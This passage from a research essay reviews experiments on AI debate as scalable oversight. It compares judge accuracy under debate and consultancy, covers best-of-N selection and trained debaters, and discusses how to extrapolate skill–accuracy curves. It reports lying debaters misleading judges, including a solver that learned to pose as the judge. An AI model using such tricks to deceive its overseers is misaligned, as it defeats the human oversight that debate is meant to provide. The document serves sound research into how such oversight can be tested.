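Two experiments used best-of-4 sampling to make their debaters slightly stronger. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and used about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four drafts of each argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judge had no part in this choice, so the method favoured arguments the debater rated highly and did little to find a particular judge's weaknesses.

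When the debaters could read an article and the judge could not, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On five tasks with no hidden text, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the comparison with the judge answering alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Effect of debate |
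|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = .10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

The researchers think Gemma was too weak a judge to learn much from the arguments, while Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and had no stronger model to learn from. A stronger debater might have changed the result for Pro 1.5, because that explanation depends on the gap between judge and debater.

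They also rated five debaters, including Pro 1.5 with and without selection, using 512 pairings of one-turn arguments. Their ratings use 500 in place of 400 in the Elo formula, so a gap of 100 points corresponds to 80 on the usual scale. Selection seemed to raise Pro 1.5's rating but didn't significantly raise judge accuracy. The researchers took this as a mildly bad sign for debate training, which best-of-N selection is supposed to imitate. But it isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the crossed model predicts no change in accuracy if selection helps both sides equally.

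They also tested what happens when a model chooses which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the model whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice than in consultancy, but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Developers would want a training signal to show this pattern, though the models' honesty training may have made wrong choices easier to expose.

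Elasky and Nakasako reported much worse results in February 2026, before their work on the five pairings. They tested programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini debaters and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B debaters. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could accept or reject both solutions. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Showing the judge the solutions with no arguments usually worked at least as well as debate or consultancy.

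The judge, GPT-5-nano, had most trouble when both solutions were wrong. On programming problems with two GPT-5-mini solutions, it judged these cases correctly 62% of the time after consultancies and 11% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako think that seeing two confident opponents answer each other's objections led the judge to conclude that one of them must be right. This is a weakness of the judge, and perhaps of the rules, but it isn't evidence that lies beat the truth, because neither debater was defending a correct solution.

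The one win for debate suggests that the debaters were also holding accuracy back. It came on ARC-AGI puzzles, with a single GPT-5-mini solution and a critic:

| Judge accuracy | One draft | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

Debaters and consultants had the same amount of selection, so the comparison is fair, and selection reversed the result. An experimenter who had tested only the conditions in the first column would have rejected debate for this task. But on programming problems with a single solution, selection helped consultancy more than debate, by about two points for each family of models. Selection also applied only to the arguments, so it couldn't make a wrong solution harder to recognise.

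Experiments with trained debaters are inconclusive. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The August 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind mainly measured how well the solver did.

### Testing the threshold conjecture

The threshold conjecture in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is about what happens to a judge as the debaters become very good. Plotting judge accuracy against debater skill would give a rising curve for a judge above the threshold and a falling one for a judge below it. If s is the skill of two well-matched debaters, then

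$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + b_j s$$

with b positive for good judges and negative for bad ones. A model in which the judge's ability is only an added constant can't represent this, since its curves for different judges would all have the same slope. The table shows two invented judges, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 for the first and a = 0.6 and b = −0.3 for the second.

| Debater skill | First judge | Second judge |
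|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 65% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 43% |

With the weakest debaters, the second judge looks better. An experiment that tests each judge at one level of debater skill measures only one row of this table, so it can't show the slope, which is what the conjecture is about. Most recent comparisons between judges have this limit, and show only which judges benefit from a particular debater.

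In the tasks without hidden text, debate hurt both the weakest and the strongest judge, which suggests that a single threshold is too simple. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their model judges and suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. They call this tentative, and their human judges don't fit it neatly, since those judges probably had the largest gap and still benefited.

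Both ideas could be true. A strong judge may gain nothing from an equally strong debater but a great deal from a better one, in which case its curve would rise as the debaters improve. An experimenter could test this by keeping the judge fixed and varying the debaters from well below its ability to well above it.

The best evidence for amplification comes from another part of Carro and colleagues' experiment, in which they told the model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

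| Judge | Given a true belief | Given a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | improved | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | improved | 3.5% → 20.2% |

For the first two judges, debate strengthened whatever belief they started with, much as Irving and Askell feared for biased judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth whichever belief it started with. All three models were over 84% accurate when they weren't assigned a belief, so they seem to differ in how readily they revise a belief rather than in what they know. This fits Irving and Askell's view that a judge's willingness to adjust is important.

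Another possible explanation is that the judges defended the belief because they were following instructions to hold it, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found the two instructions contradictory. The debaters' skill didn't vary either, so the table gives no slopes. It does suggest an easy way to choose judges for a full test, by giving each candidate a false belief and checking whether an honest argument can correct that belief.

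### Beyond the strongest debater tested

Sampling error alone can make it hard to predict from a skill–accuracy curve how accurate a judge will be with debaters that don't exist yet, though this is the curve's most tempting use. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of 256 debates at one skill level, and in 74% of 256 debates between debaters rated 100 Elo points higher. A straight line through these two points predicts 86% accuracy for debaters another 300 points up, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to more than 100%.

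With 10,000 debates at each level, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 90%, but only if accuracy follows a straight line, and there is no good reason to assume it does. A liar may improve gradually for a long time and then discover a trick that works on most questions, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did when it learned to pose as the judge. Similarly, the Go program's ratings did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack.

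The curve may also depend on how the debaters became strong. Suppose the judge is 76% accurate with debaters that reached a rating of 200 through best-of-N, and 66% accurate with debaters that reached the same rating through training. Drawing a single line from the weaker debaters through both points would hide the most important finding, that the liar learned something from training that it did not gain from best-of-N. Labeling each point with its method would keep this visible.

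The curve supports more definite conclusions within the range tested. If accuracy stays high up to the strongest debaters, the judge can probably handle other debaters of that strength, prepared in the same way, on the same kind of question. If accuracy falls as the liar improves, and doesn't recover after the honest debater has trained against the new lies, that is good evidence against using this judge with stronger debaters. Accuracy could still recover later, but a developer would need to see that happen before relying on it.

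A second curve, in which only the liar's effort increases, is useful for planning. Its horizontal axis can show computing power, which a developer knows in advance, whereas nobody knows a future system's rating until it has debated. If accuracy falls by two points each time the liar's computing power doubles, and that trend continues, a liar with a thousand times as much (about ten doublings) would lower the judge's accuracy by about twenty points. This is only a rough warning, since one new trick could lower accuracy by as much at any point.

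Experimenters can at least test their own extrapolations. Before looking at the results for the strongest debaters, they can fit the curve to the weaker ones, write down the judge accuracy it predicts for the strongest, and then compare that with the actual results. If the prediction is wrong, they shouldn't trust the curve for debaters stronger than any they have. If it is right, they can repeat the test whenever a stronger debater becomes available, ideally one built from a different model or trained by people who want the prediction to fail.
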